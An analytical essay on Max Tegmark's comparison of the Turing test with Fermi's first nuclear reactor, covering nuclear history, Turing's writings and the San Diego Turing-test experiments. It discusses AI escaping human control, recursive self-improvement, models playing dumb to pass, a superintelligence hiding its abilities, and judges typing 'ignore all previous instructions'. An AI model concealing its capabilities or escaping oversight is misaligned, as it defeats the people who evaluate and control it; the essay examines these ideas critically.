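# Max Tegmark's comparison of the Turing test with the first nuclear reactor

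## What Tegmark argues and where he has said it

Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who began in cosmology and turned to AI research around 2016. He is also president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to TIME, but no pause followed.

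Since 2024 Tegmark has argued for urgency about AI by comparing the Turing test with the first nuclear reactor. A team under Enrico Fermi started that reactor, Chicago Pile-1, at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942. It was harmless, but physicists could tell from it that an atomic bomb was only a few years away. Tegmark thinks that AI able to pass the Turing test is the same kind of warning about AI that humans cannot control.

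In the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge converses by text and must say whether the other party is a person or a machine. In his TIME essay *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can, including developing AI. He defines superintelligence as "general intelligence far beyond human level". He expects AGI to lead to superintelligence because an AGI could design a better AI system, which could then design a better one, with fewer and fewer people involved. This is usually called recursive self-improvement.

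### The argument in five steps

Tegmark gave a full version of the comparison in Sana's *What we can’t ignore in the AI revolution*, an episode of the podcast Strange Loop. The host, Joel Hellermark, asked which historical invention was most like AI, and Tegmark answered with the reactor. He told the story again in May 2024, in an interview with the Guardian at the AI summit in Seoul, and added there that the reactor had removed the largest obstacle to a bomb. Taken together, the two interviews give this argument:

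1. The 1942 reactor was no danger to anyone, being small and low in energy output. But it cleared the biggest remaining hurdle to a bomb.
2. Physicists could therefore tell that the bomb was a few years off. Less than three years later the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.
3. Turing expected machines to become as smart as people, then quickly much smarter, and by default to take control. He offered his test as a sign that this was close.
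4. Language models pass the test, or nearly do.
5. So uncontrollable AI may be only a few years away, and people should start preparing now.

The argument relies on the idea of a warning sign, an event that is not dangerous in itself but makes a dangerous one more likely to follow soon. This helps Tegmark, because a listener can find today's chatbots unthreatening and still accept his argument, just as someone in 1942 could have seen the pile of graphite and uranium in Chicago as a warning without fearing the pile itself.

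The comparison requires a reason to think that uncontrollable AI follows from conversational AI roughly as the bomb followed from the reactor. One reason Tegmark gives is Turing's authority. In the podcast, he presents the test as Turing's "canary in the coal mine". The phrase is Tegmark's own, and he does not discuss whether Turing meant the test that way.

Another reason comes from earlier in the same conversation, when Tegmark told Hellermark that four years before, most of his colleagues had thought anything as capable as ChatGPT was decades away. They assumed nobody could build a machine with a command of language and human knowledge until scientists understood how the brain does it. Tegmark compared this to someone in 1900 thinking that nobody could build a flying machine before building a mechanical bird. If language was the part experts expected to take longest, mastering it looks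 something like clearing the biggest hurdle. Tegmark does not draw this parallel himself, but it is the nearest thing in the podcast to an AI counterpart of the first step.

He also describes how the remaining distance might close. Hellermark objected that current models do not improve themselves, since companies buy enormous amounts of computing power and spend months training each one. Tegmark replied that the shift to self-improvement is gradual. Programmers already use AI to write code faster, so AI already speeds up AI development, with people still in the loop. He expects their number to fall as it did in Swedish farming, which once employed almost everyone and now employs about one person in a hundred. Once no people are left in the loop, he argues, progress speeds up again. In the TIME essay, he suggests that the time AI takes to double in capability could shrink from years to weeks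 or hours.

Some of what Tegmark told Hellermark fits the comparison less well. Asked what models still lacked to reason better, he said that he did not know and that nobody knew exactly. He expected people to remember the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, as the vacuum tube of AI, a first workable technology that better ones soon replace. According to Sana's transcript, he was confident that those better designs would arrive within "not too many years". Still, if the biggest hurdle has been cleared, it is odd that an unknown ingredient is missing. A physicist could accept everything Tegmark said about transformers and conclude that the AI equivalent of Chicago Pile-1 had yet to be built.

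The phrase "a few years" comes from the nuclear half of the comparison, and Tegmark hedges it, saying only that people "might have a few years". He offers no separate forecast for AI in the podcast. When he argued in the TIME essay that AGI was near, he relied on expert opinions, which were less precise. He quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who had lowered his estimate for general-purpose AI from 20–50 years to "20 years or less", with five years a possibility. He also cited a forecasting site on which the predicted gap between AGI and superintelligence was under a year. Hinton's range would allow for two decades of preparation, while the reactor story suggests about three years.

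### How the comparison took shape

Tegmark made most of the argument before he made the comparison. His TIME essay appeared on 25 April 2023, six weeks after the release of GPT-4, and the online text does not mention Fermi or a reactor. Its main metaphor is an asteroid, taken from the film *Don't Look Up*, in which astronomers find a comet heading for Earth and cannot get anyone to act. But the essay already includes the claim about the Turing test, that GPT-4 "basically passes" it, which Tegmark attributes to Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun. In early May, Fortune (2023) also reported that Bengio believed the latest language models already passed.

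In the essay, though, Tegmark introduces the test as something that people once viewed as a test for AGI. On that reading, a machine that passes has general intelligence, or at least what an earlier generation would have called general intelligence. In the later podcast, passing means only that dangerous AI is close. This second reading is easier to defend. GPT-4 still did some intellectual tasks badly in 2023, which is evidence against calling it an AGI but hardly any evidence against treating it as a sign that AGI was coming.

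Tegmark's 2023 TED talk comes closer to the full argument. In Video Highlight's summary of the talk, *How to Keep AI Under Control*, he reports the view that language models have mastered language and knowledge well enough to pass the Turing test, and soon afterwards he cites Turing's prediction that machines would by default take control. The summary does not mention a reactor. In his long interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, from April 2023, Tegmark does draw a comparison with another science, saying that biologists paused some gene editing in the 1970s because they feared its unpredictable effects. Video Highlight's summary of that interview, *Max Tegmark*, does not mention Fermi when it covers GPT-4 and the case for a pause.

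The earliest full version found is therefore the Sana podcast. Sana re-released the episode in June 2025, but Tegmark most likely recorded it in spring 2024, some weeks before the Seoul summit in late May. He mentions that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who died in March 2024, had died "just very recently". He also mentions a new book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and a newly released paper on Quiet-STaR, a method that lets a language model think before it produces each word. Both came out that same month. This evidence is not exact enough to rule out a recording date after the summit.

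Tegmark words the comparison differently in the podcast and the Guardian interview. In the podcast he calls the reactor story "a nice analogy" and says that the "Enrico Fermi moment" comes when machines can fool a lot of people into thinking they are human. In the Guardian interview he says that models which can pass the test are "the same warning" for the kind of AI that people can lose control over. The first wording describes a stage in a story, which can be reached roughly, while the second is a claim about evidence. It implies that we can learn as much about uncontrollable AI from a machine passing the test as physicists learned about the bomb from the reactor, which is much harder to show. The podcast transcript is machine-made, so single words in it should not be given too much weight, but the difference goes beyond a single word. Times News (2024) has already blurred it by printing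 "similar" where the Guardian has "same" in its report of the Seoul interview.

Tegmark leaves open whether a machine has passed the Turing test. He told Hellermark that "you can squabble about whether it's passed" or will pass the following year, but "we're roughly there". A year's difference hardly affects his advice to start preparing. The 1942 case was different, because a chain reaction either sustains itself or dies out, and nobody disputed whether Fermi's had worked.

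He has kept using the comparison, or parts of it. At the Web Summit in Lisbon in November 2024, according to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024), he said that AI had arguably passed the Turing test already, but his nuclear reference was to the Manhattan Project's budget rather than the reactor. In a later interview with the podcast Theories of Everything, he again compared the Turing test, as a warning sign, with Fermi's chain reaction, according to Video Highlight's *Max Tegmark Says Physics Just Swallowed AI*. The interview mentions GPT-5, so it probably dates from August 2025 or later.

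That summary also includes a point missing from the 2024 podcast, that further progress in AI will be largely a matter of engineering. If the summary is accurate, Tegmark had strengthened the comparison, since the reactor was a good warning partly because the remaining work was mostly of a kind that people knew how to organise and pay for. In spring 2024, however, he had said that nobody knew exactly what the models were missing.

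### What Tegmark uses it for

In the podcast, Tegmark makes the comparison directly after arguing for safety standards like those in medicine. A drug company that announces a miracle cure for cancer cannot start selling it the next day, because the regulator will ask for a clinical trial first. This rule makes the company responsible for working out the side effects and gives everyone else time. He says that aircraft and cars have similar standards, but that an American company would be free to release GPT-5 tomorrow.

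Tegmark estimates that 99% of what excites people about AI, such as better medicine and more efficient companies, has nothing to do with building smarter-than-human systems that nobody knows how to control. He thinks standards would slow down only the remaining 1%. The figure is rhetorical, and he gives no source for it. His account of self-improvement also makes the harmless benefits hard to separate from the dangerous systems, because a tool that helps programmers write software faster is one of those benefits but also brings the dangerous systems closer.

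In this argument, the reactor comparison supports only the deadline. Standards take years to write, so if only a few years remain, governments have to begin before the danger is visible. The comparison doesn't show whether clinical trials are a good model for AI, or who should run them. Someone who wanted the United States to reach AGI first could take the same deadline as a reason to go faster. Tegmark needs a separate argument against that view, and he makes one in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), his essay on the "entente" strategy, under which a coalition of democracies would try to gain a clear lead in powerful AI. The essay opens by claiming that the strategy is against America's own security interests, because the only winners of an AGI race between the US and China would be machines.

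In Seoul, Tegmark used the comparison to accuse industry of diverting the world's attention from the risk of extinction. He told the Guardian that this had delayed regulation. Extreme risks had been high on the agenda at the first international AI summit, which governments held in Britain six months earlier, but the Seoul meeting covered a wider range of safety questions. The comparison makes the delay look reckless, because if the warning has already come, each summit spent on other subjects uses up part of the short time that remains. The accusation would still need separate evidence, since the comparison doesn't show what companies did or why.

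He had been working towards that charge for a year. In the TIME essay, Tegmark complained that media, politicians and researchers talked about every risk except superintelligence, and wrote that it was "logical for tech companies to fear regulation". But he also offered more innocent explanations, such as that people struggle to imagine exponential change. He said he supported more work on bias, job losses and the other harms he listed, but objected to leaving out extinction.

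Separately from this comparison, Tegmark proposed in 2025 that AI companies should calculate the odds of losing control of their systems. He modeled this on the physicist Arthur Compton's calculation of the odds of catastrophe before the first nuclear bomb test.

Other people seem to have made little use of the reactor comparison. News sites repeated it after Seoul and attributed it to Tegmark, but didn't develop it. The programme listing for Theories of Everything's *Max Tegmark* gives it the chapter title "Fermi's AI Analogy", which attributes the comparison to Fermi instead of Tegmark.

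## What the 1942 reactor proved and what the bomb still needed

Tegmark's argument starts with two claims about the 1940s. He thinks the Chicago reactor cleared the biggest remaining hurdle to a bomb, and that physicists could tell from the reactor that a bomb was a few years away. The second claim is more accurate, although the physicists had made their estimate before the reactor ran.

### How a chain reaction grows

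When a neutron hits a uranium atom, the atom sometimes splits, or fissions, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons. Some of these neutrons split other atoms. Whether the process keeps going depends on the multiplication factor, k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes.

Suppose 100 atoms split at once. If k is 0.99, they cause 99 fissions in the next generation, 98 in the one after that, and only about 37 after a hundred generations. If k is 1.01, the number of fissions rises to 101, then 102, and reaches about 270 after a hundred generations. After five hundred generations, the first reaction has almost died out, while the second has reached about 14,500 fissions per generation.

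Getting k above 1 with natural uranium is hard. More than 99% of it is uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons without splitting. The rare uranium-235 splits easily, but mostly when hit by slow neutrons. Fermi and the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard therefore proposed embedding lumps of uranium in graphite, which slows neutrons down. Impurities still absorb some neutrons, and others escape through the surface. A bigger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through the surface, so it can sustain a chain reaction even when a smaller pile of the same materials can't.

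Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, estimated that k would have averaged about 1.054 in an infinitely large pile of the same materials. In the actual Chicago reactor, k was only about 1.0006 because neutron leakage used up nearly all of the surplus above 1.

When each generation of neutrons is 1.0006 times as large as the last, a reaction takes about 1,150 generations to double. A neutron in graphite lasts roughly a thousandth of a second, so the reactor's output would have doubled about every second if every neutron had appeared at the moment of fission. But a small percentage appear later, which slows the growth. Fermi measured a doubling time of about a minute, which left plenty of time to control the reaction by hand.

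### The run of 2 December 1942

The reactor stood in a racquets court beneath the west stands of Stagg Field, the University of Chicago's stadium, though Tegmark told the Guardian that it was under a football field. The room measured 30 by 60 feet, the size of a court for racquets, an older game than squash that is played on a larger court. Many accounts mistakenly call the room a squash court.

The pile contained almost 400 tons of graphite and more than six tons of uranium metal, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical*. It also contained 34 or 50 tons of uranium oxide, depending on the account. It had no radiation shield or cooling system. Fermi thought that obtaining so much very pure graphite and uranium was probably the "greatest single difficulty" of the whole development.

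The team knew almost exactly when the pile would work. Every night during construction, they left a piece of indium foil near the centre and measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. They divided the square of the pile's effective radius by that activity. If the material itself had a k of exactly 1, the result would have stayed constant as the pile grew. Instead it fell from 390 at the 15th layer to 9.5 at the 54th. It was on course to reach zero at about the 56th layer, and the team stopped building at the 57th.

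Rods and strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, held the reaction down until 2 December, when a young physicist, George Weil, drew out the last rod in stages. Each time he moved it, the neutron count rose and then levelled off, and Fermi predicted where it would stop. Allardice and Trapnell (1982) describe the day in *The First Reactor*, drawing on interviews with more than a dozen of the 43 scientists present.

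The levelling off showed that the reaction could not yet sustain itself. A few uranium atoms always split without being hit, so even a dormant pile has some stray neutrons. Below a k of 1, each of these starts a chain that dies out. At 0.99, for example, the chain averages 100 neutrons (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² and so on), so a steady supply of strays gives a steady count, whereas above 1 the count keeps rising.

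In mid-afternoon Fermi asked Weil to pull the control rod out another foot. He told Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the Chicago project, that this time the neutron count would keep climbing. For several minutes he calculated the rate of rise on a slide rule. The count was growing exponentially, and he announced that the reaction was self-sustaining.

The reactor reached about half a watt before the shutdown at 3:53. The usual running time of 28 minutes assumes that Weil made the last withdrawal at 3:25, but a note in the same booklet gives 3:36 as the accepted official time, which leaves 17 minutes. Ten days later the team ran it at about 200 watts. They went no higher because of the radiation reaching people in and around the building.

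Tegmark is therefore right that the reactor did no harm, though this owed a lot to how Fermi ran it. The Atomic Energy Commission's official historians, quoted by the U.S. Department of Energy, called the run "a possibly catastrophic experiment" in a densely populated area. One physicist stood ready with an axe to cut the rope holding up an emergency rod, and three others waited above the pile with a cadmium solution to pour in.

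### What was still missing

The run proved that people could start a chain reaction in ordinary uranium, control it and stop it. This mattered for a bomb because a large enough reactor would produce quantities of plutonium, a new element that forms when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron. Physicists expected plutonium to be explosive.

Chicago Pile-1 was far too small to produce the plutonium for a bomb. At 200 watts, it would have needed more than a decade to make one gram. The production reactors that DuPont later built at Hanford, in Washington State, were each designed to run at 250 million watts.

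Two weeks after the run, Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, told the vice president, the secretary of war and the army chief of staff that the scheme for using atomic energy had been "reduced to practice" (Bush, 1942, *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*). He said engineers still had to find ways to remove the heat, control a large reactor and protect its workers from intense radiation, and chemists would have to extract and purify the plutonium. He also warned that plutonium might not explode, and that nobody could be sure until about half a kilogram of it existed.

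The project then had to design a weapon, since Fermi's experiment was meant to run slowly and a bomb has to release its energy as fast as possible. In December 1942 the army was still acquiring the New Mexico site for the weapons laboratory, later known as Los Alamos. The estimated amount of material needed for each bomb had more than doubled since June. In 1944 the laboratory found that its first design would not work with plutonium from reactors, and reorganised to develop a harder one. It tested that design in the Trinity explosion on 16 July 1945.

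### Whether this was the biggest hurdle

If the reactor had been the one great obstacle, we might expect the United States to have waited for it before committing itself. The government did most of its committing beforehand:

- **9 October 1941.** President Roosevelt told Bush to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but not to go beyond research and development, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*.
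- **17 June 1942.** Roosevelt approved work on several methods of making bomb material at once. The Nuclear Museum gives his only key question as "Do you have the money?"
- **12 November 1942.** The committee in charge of the project sent three methods, including the reactor, straight to full scale without pilot plants, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts.
- **1 December 1942.** General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, authorised DuPont to design and build the plutonium plant.
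- **2 December 1942.** Chicago Pile-1 ran.
- **10 December 1942.** The Military Policy Committee (1942) decided to carry the Chicago method forward "full blast".
- **28 December 1942.** Roosevelt approved full-scale plants, in a programme that eventually cost more than $2 billion.

A review committee led by Warren Lewis, a chemical engineer at MIT, had also endorsed the reactor project before returning to Chicago on 2 December. One member, Crawford Greenewalt of DuPont, watched the run. A history from Y-12, the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, says the chain reaction was by then a "foregone conclusion". The epilogue to Allardice and Trapnell's booklet says the success was not "especially decisive" in pushing the project forward.

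I don't think the spending settles the matter on its own, since governments at war bet on things that might fail. In May 1941 Fermi put the odds of getting a chain reaction with uranium and graphite at about even. His group then built about thirty smaller piles, and by July 1942 their measurements were good enough to choose a design for the full-sized one. Most of the doubt disappeared gradually over those months.

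A bigger problem with calling the reactor the "single biggest hurdle" is that one of the two kinds of bomb did not need it. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium-235, which factories at Oak Ridge separated from ordinary uranium. The Lewis committee thought that gaseous diffusion, one of the separation methods, had the best overall chance of success and that the reactor was possibly the fastest route. Trinity and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium, so a failure in Chicago would have been a serious setback for the United States, but it would not have ended the bomb project.

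Groves later called the run the most important scientific event in the development of atomic power. That description is reasonable and gives Tegmark some support. The run probably settled the last big scientific question about the reactor route, but making the material for a bomb was the biggest hurdle in money and labour.

### Who knew, and what they expected

Tegmark's claim about the timing is better supported. In May 1941 a National Academy of Sciences committee chaired by Compton estimated that scientists might achieve a chain reaction within 18 months, which was almost exactly right. The committee thought bombs might be possible within a year of the first chain reaction if reactors could make plutonium in quantity. But it allowed some years for development because of the hazards, and concluded that bombs could "hardly be anticipated before 1945".

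The reactor's success did not bring forward the expected date of a bomb. In June 1942 Bush and his deputy, the chemist James Conant, had told Roosevelt to expect one by early 1944. In the December report, Bush gave an extremely small chance of regular production by June 1944, a somewhat better one by the start of 1945, and a "good chance" by the end of June 1945. The Trinity test came about two weeks later. The December forecasts were good, but Bush based them on assumptions about factories and wartime priorities as well as on the physics. He wrote that nobody could predict the date if the project did not get the highest priorities.

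The result was secret, so only people inside the project could draw conclusions from it. Compton telephoned Conant at Harvard, partly because Conant doubted that the reactor was the best route to a bomb. They had no agreed code, so Compton improvised one. "The Italian navigator has landed in the New World," he said. Conant asked how the natives were, and Compton replied that they were "very friendly". (In Atomic Archive's version, he replied that everyone had "landed safe and happy".)

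Fermi's wife, Laura, gave a party that evening. Guest after guest congratulated her husband, but nobody would tell her why. Leona Woods, one of his physicists, whispered that he had sunk a Japanese admiral. Laura learned the real reason in 1945, when she read the government's published history of the project.

In the Guardian interview, Tegmark describes leading physicists as badly alarmed by the news, but the scene in the racquets court was calmer. People smiled, some applauded quietly, and the theorist Eugene Wigner produced a bottle of Chianti, which the group drank from paper cups without a toast. They hoped they had done it before the Germans. Fermi recalled ten years later that they took the run to mean that large-scale atomic energy "would be only a matter of time".

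Szilard comes closest to Tegmark's description. In a recollection published by the American Institute of Physics, he describes staying behind with Fermi after the crowd had left, shaking his hand and saying that the day would go down "as a black day in the history of mankind". But he already knew of the danger before the reactor ran, and credited H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, written before the First World War, in which countries fight with atomic bombs. He did not conclude that the work should stop, because he feared that Germany would get the bomb first and force the United States to surrender. "We had no choice, or we thought we had no choice," he said. Bush also thought it possible that Germany was six months or a year ahead, but the German project never achieved a self-sustaining reaction.

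### From first reactor to first bomb

The United States did take "a few years" to get from its first reactor to a bomb, but the gap was very different in other countries. The table shows the time from each country's first self-sustaining reactor to its first nuclear test, to the nearest month.

| Country | First reactor | First nuclear test | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Chicago Pile-1, 2 December 1942 | 16 July 1945 | 2 years 7 months |
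| Soviet Union | F-1, Moscow, 25 December 1946 | 29 August 1949 | 2 years 8 months |
| Britain | GLEEP, Harwell, 15 August 1947 | 3 October 1952 | 5 years 2 months |
| France | Zoé, near Paris, 15 December 1948 | 13 February 1960 | 11 years 2 months |
| Canada | ZEEP, Chalk River, 5 September 1945 | None | No bomb |

The two short intervals were in countries whose governments treated the bomb as an emergency. Stalin ordered an all-out programme in August 1945, more than a year before the Soviet reactor ran, and spies had supplied the American plutonium design, which the first Soviet bomb copied. Britain's government decided in January 1947 to build a bomb, but it had less money and its plutonium reactors did not start until 1950. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, so they did not have to start from nothing after a 1946 American law cut off most cooperation.

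In France the delay was largely political. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the country's atomic energy commission when Zoé started, opposed making weapons, and the government dismissed him in 1950. Serious preparations for a bomb began only in the mid-1950s. If we count from then, France took about as long as Britain.

These intervals are not independent trials of how long a bomb takes after a reactor, because every country after the United States already knew that a bomb would work, which Fermi's team did not know in 1942. None of the later intervals was shorter than the American one, though one might expect this knowledge to have shortened them.

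Canada built the first working reactor outside the United States, with a staff that included British and French experts. In 1947 it started up a much larger reactor that could make plutonium. Canada had a better technical start than France, but no Canadian government chose to build a bomb.

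## What the Turing test measures and whether AI has passed it

Tegmark says that Turing offered his test as an early warning of machines taking control, and that language models pass it or nearly do. Language models now pass a short version with ordinary judges, but there is much less support in Turing's writings for the claim that he meant a pass as a warning.

### Turing's game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?" with a more precise one. He began with a game in which an interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

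Later in the paper, the machine competes against a man instead of a woman, which is closer to the test as people usually describe it.

Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a chess problem and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The imaginary witness declines to write the sonnet and solves the chess problem. After about thirty seconds, it gives the sum as 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing expected a machine playing the game to make some mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would give it away.

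Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning, so the machine would win at least 30% of the time. He didn't present this figure as a pass mark. The closest the paper comes to one is its comparison with the original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman. If the man fooled the interrogator 40% of the time, for example, a machine would have to do so about as often.

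Jack Copeland, a philosopher who edited Turing's papers, points out in his introduction to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that Turing called success in the imitation game a criterion for thinking, not a definition of it. A machine might think in a way so unlike ours that any judge would identify it at once. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a machine can't think, and the debate is about what passing shows.

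### Whether Turing meant it as a warning

Turing's 1950 paper does not present the test as a warning of danger, although Tegmark called it Turing's "canary in the coal mine". Turing discussed the danger of thinking machines only briefly, under what he named the "Heads in the Sand" objection. He wrote that some people hope machines cannot think because the consequences would be too dreadful. He thought this fear affected most people who considered the matter, and that they needed consolation more than an answer.

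The prediction about control comes from *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk that Turing gave on BBC radio in 1951. He asked his listeners to assume that intelligent machines were possible. Once machine thinking had started, he said, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Tegmark reports this prediction fairly, including how quickly Turing expected machines to outstrip us, but Turing did not mention the imitation game in that talk.

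Turing did mention both the test and the danger of machines surpassing us in another BBC talk, broadcast on 15 May 1951. Allan Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, quotes his forecast that by the end of the century a machine's typed answers could be extremely hard to tell from a man's. According to Bernardo Gonçalves (2020), in *Machines will think*, Turing used the test to argue that computers could behave like brains, and raised the danger only at the end of the talk. Turing expected machines to do well in the test by about 2000 but called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote", so he probably did not think it would follow within a few years of their success.

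Tegmark's reading is best understood as an inference from these texts. If a machine that plays the game well is thinking, and thinking machines soon surpass people, then passing the test is a sign of trouble ahead. Turing seems to have believed both premises and might have accepted the conclusion, but he does not appear to have drawn it himself.

Turing also cared how a machine had come to do well, which makes the inference less safe. In the *Heretical Theory* talk, he argued that an elaborate enough machine could do well on any range of tests, but that this would hardly prove that it simulated a human mind. It might keep making the same sort of mistake and be unable to correct itself. A machine that learned from experience would impress him much more.

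Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, thinks that language models meet this condition closely enough to pass, because they learn from data and do not rely on prepared tricks. But he denies that Turing wanted anyone to run the game with real judges. He reads it as a thought experiment that Turing used against critics such as the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who did not accept that machines could think. He sees the choice of an ordinary person as judge as a half-serious way to tease people who felt sure of human superiority.

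Turing's friend Robin Gandy, whom Copeland quotes, similarly described the paper as "propaganda" meant to persuade philosophers and scientists to take machine intelligence seriously. He recalled Turing giggling while reading parts of it aloud. Gonçalves describes Turing's vision as partly a warning against humanity's excessive dominance over nature. This is nearly the opposite of Tegmark's message, since Tegmark wants people to keep control.

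Turing compared machine minds with a nuclear reactor in his 1950 paper. He suggested that most human minds are like a reactor below critical size. An idea enters like a neutron from outside, causes a disturbance and dies away. In a small number of minds, one idea leads to others until there is a whole theory. In reactor terms, such a mind has a multiplication factor above 1, meaning that each idea leads on average to more than one other.

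Turing asked whether a machine could also be "super-critical". He was answering Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to do, which she made in the nineteenth century about Charles Babbage's planned computer. So his reactor stood for originality, and he did not connect it with machines taking control. He admitted that the comparison was not a convincing argument.

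### The San Diego experiments

For *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, recruited judges and had each one talk to a single witness, either a person or a machine, and say which it was. They told GPT-4 to act like a young person who used slang, made occasional spelling mistakes and didn't take the game very seriously. Judges took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time.

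This two-party version is probably easier for a machine than Turing's game, because the judge has no real person to compare it with. When other researchers tried the three-party version with older language models, judges correctly identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) then ran the three-party version. They recruited 126 psychology students and repeated the experiment with 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. If judges couldn't tell the two apart, they would pick the AI system about half the time.

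They tested GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from February 2025, and Llama 3.1, a Meta model, with and without instructions to play a particular character. For comparison, they included GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, without such instructions, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. They used ELIZA to check that the judges were paying attention, since judges guessing at random would have picked it as the human half the time. The table shows how often judges in the 1,023 games picked the machine as the human.

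| System | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human nearly three times as often as they chose the real person. Its lead was too large to be luck in either group, so the study replicated its own result. Jones and Bergen call this the first good evidence of any machine passing the three-party test. Tegmark's judgement in spring 2024 that AI was "roughly there" turned out to be about right.

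Whether the models passed without a persona depends on the standard. Both models beat the 30% in Turing's forecast, but the students could tell them from people much more often than chance. ELIZA came within three percentage points of 30% among the Prolific judges, which suggests that 30% is too low to be a meaningful standard.

The result also provides a check on Turing's forecasts, which is relevant because Tegmark relies on his authority. If this was the first real pass, it came about 25 years later than Turing expected. He also thought a billion binary digits of storage would be enough. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, so storing them would take more than 400 times that much even at one binary digit each.

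### What a pass shows

The games were short, typically eight messages of no more than 300 characters each. Judges made small talk in 61% of games, asking about the witness's day or job, and in half they asked about things like opinions, feelings and humour. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most successful judges tried something odder, such as making a bizarre remark or telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few judges did this.

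Jones and Bergen told the models to play a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who liked video games, usually replied in fewer than five words and did not know much about the world. They chose these instructions because they did best of five sets in an earlier trial. GPT-4.5 therefore passed partly by giving less knowledgeable answers than it could have, much as Turing's imaginary witness got a sum wrong.

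Jones and Bergen consider it unimportant whether the credit belongs to the model or to the people who wrote its instructions, since a developer could train a model to behave that way without being told. That seems fair if the question is only whether AI can pass. But because the score depends on the instructions, it is a poor measure of how capable a model is. GPT-4.5's score doubled when it was given a character to play, though the model was no more intelligent. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a far less capable system.

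A pass in this experiment shows that a model can hold a fluent text conversation for about five minutes without most people being able to tell that it isn't human. Jones and Bergen point out that such models could take over parts of jobs that consist of short conversations, or trick people who think they are talking to a person.

Passing the Turing test doesn't show that a model can plan a long project, work for days without help or do original research, because five minutes of chat gives a judge almost no way to check. Recursive self-improvement depends on abilities like these. A model that passes may have them, but we would need other evidence to show it.

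### Whether a harder test would show more

Critics have long objected that the test depends too much on the judges. People readily see a mind in simple programs, a tendency known as the ELIZA effect. Jones and Bergen found a slightly different effect when they read the conversations, with many judges choosing ELIZA as the human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of AI. These verdicts depended on what people in 2025 thought AI was like, and could change as those ideas change. Judges who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were not reliably better at identifying the human.

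The test also rewards deception, because only the machine has to pretend to be human. Jones and Bergen accept that the test directly measures how humanlike a machine is, not how intelligent it is. They don't accept that simple tricks explain the result, because the machine had to seem more human than a real person in the same game. This is a good reply to the claim that the machine won only through slang and missing punctuation, but it would be stronger if the real people had been answering difficult questions. In five minutes of small talk, a machine playing a well-chosen character may seem more human than a real person.

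Defenders of the test can answer that Turing's version was much more open than this. He wrote that questions could cover almost any field of human endeavour, and Copeland says the judge may make them as penetrating as he or she likes. Turing compared the game to an oral exam, which shows whether a student understands a subject or has only memorised it. A chatty persona would not help much if a mathematician spent an afternoon asking a witness to find the error in a proof, or if a programmer asked for working code.

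In principle, a machine could pass even that test without thinking. In 1956 the computer scientists Claude Shannon and John McCarthy imagined one that looked up its replies in a table of every possible conversation. Copeland answers that such a machine could exist only in a world very different from ours. The table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, and Gonçalves cites an estimate by the computer scientist Stuart Shieber that a machine with a memory as large as the known universe could converse for less than a minute. Any real machine that passed a long and searching test would have to work out most of its answers.

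A pass of that kind would be strong evidence of general intelligence, and would suit Tegmark's argument better than the one in San Diego. Jones and Bergen suggest trying longer games, expert judges and rewards for correct verdicts next. Turing said in a 1952 radio discussion that the judge should not be an expert on machines, which would still allow experts on other subjects.

Even then, the judge would see only what the witness wrote. Turing ruled out practical demonstrations, so an expert judge could ask for a research plan but could not watch the machine carry it out over several months. The human witness would also need to be an expert, since otherwise a good answer to a specialist question would identify the machine. For the same reason, a superintelligence would have to avoid giving any answer too good for a person.

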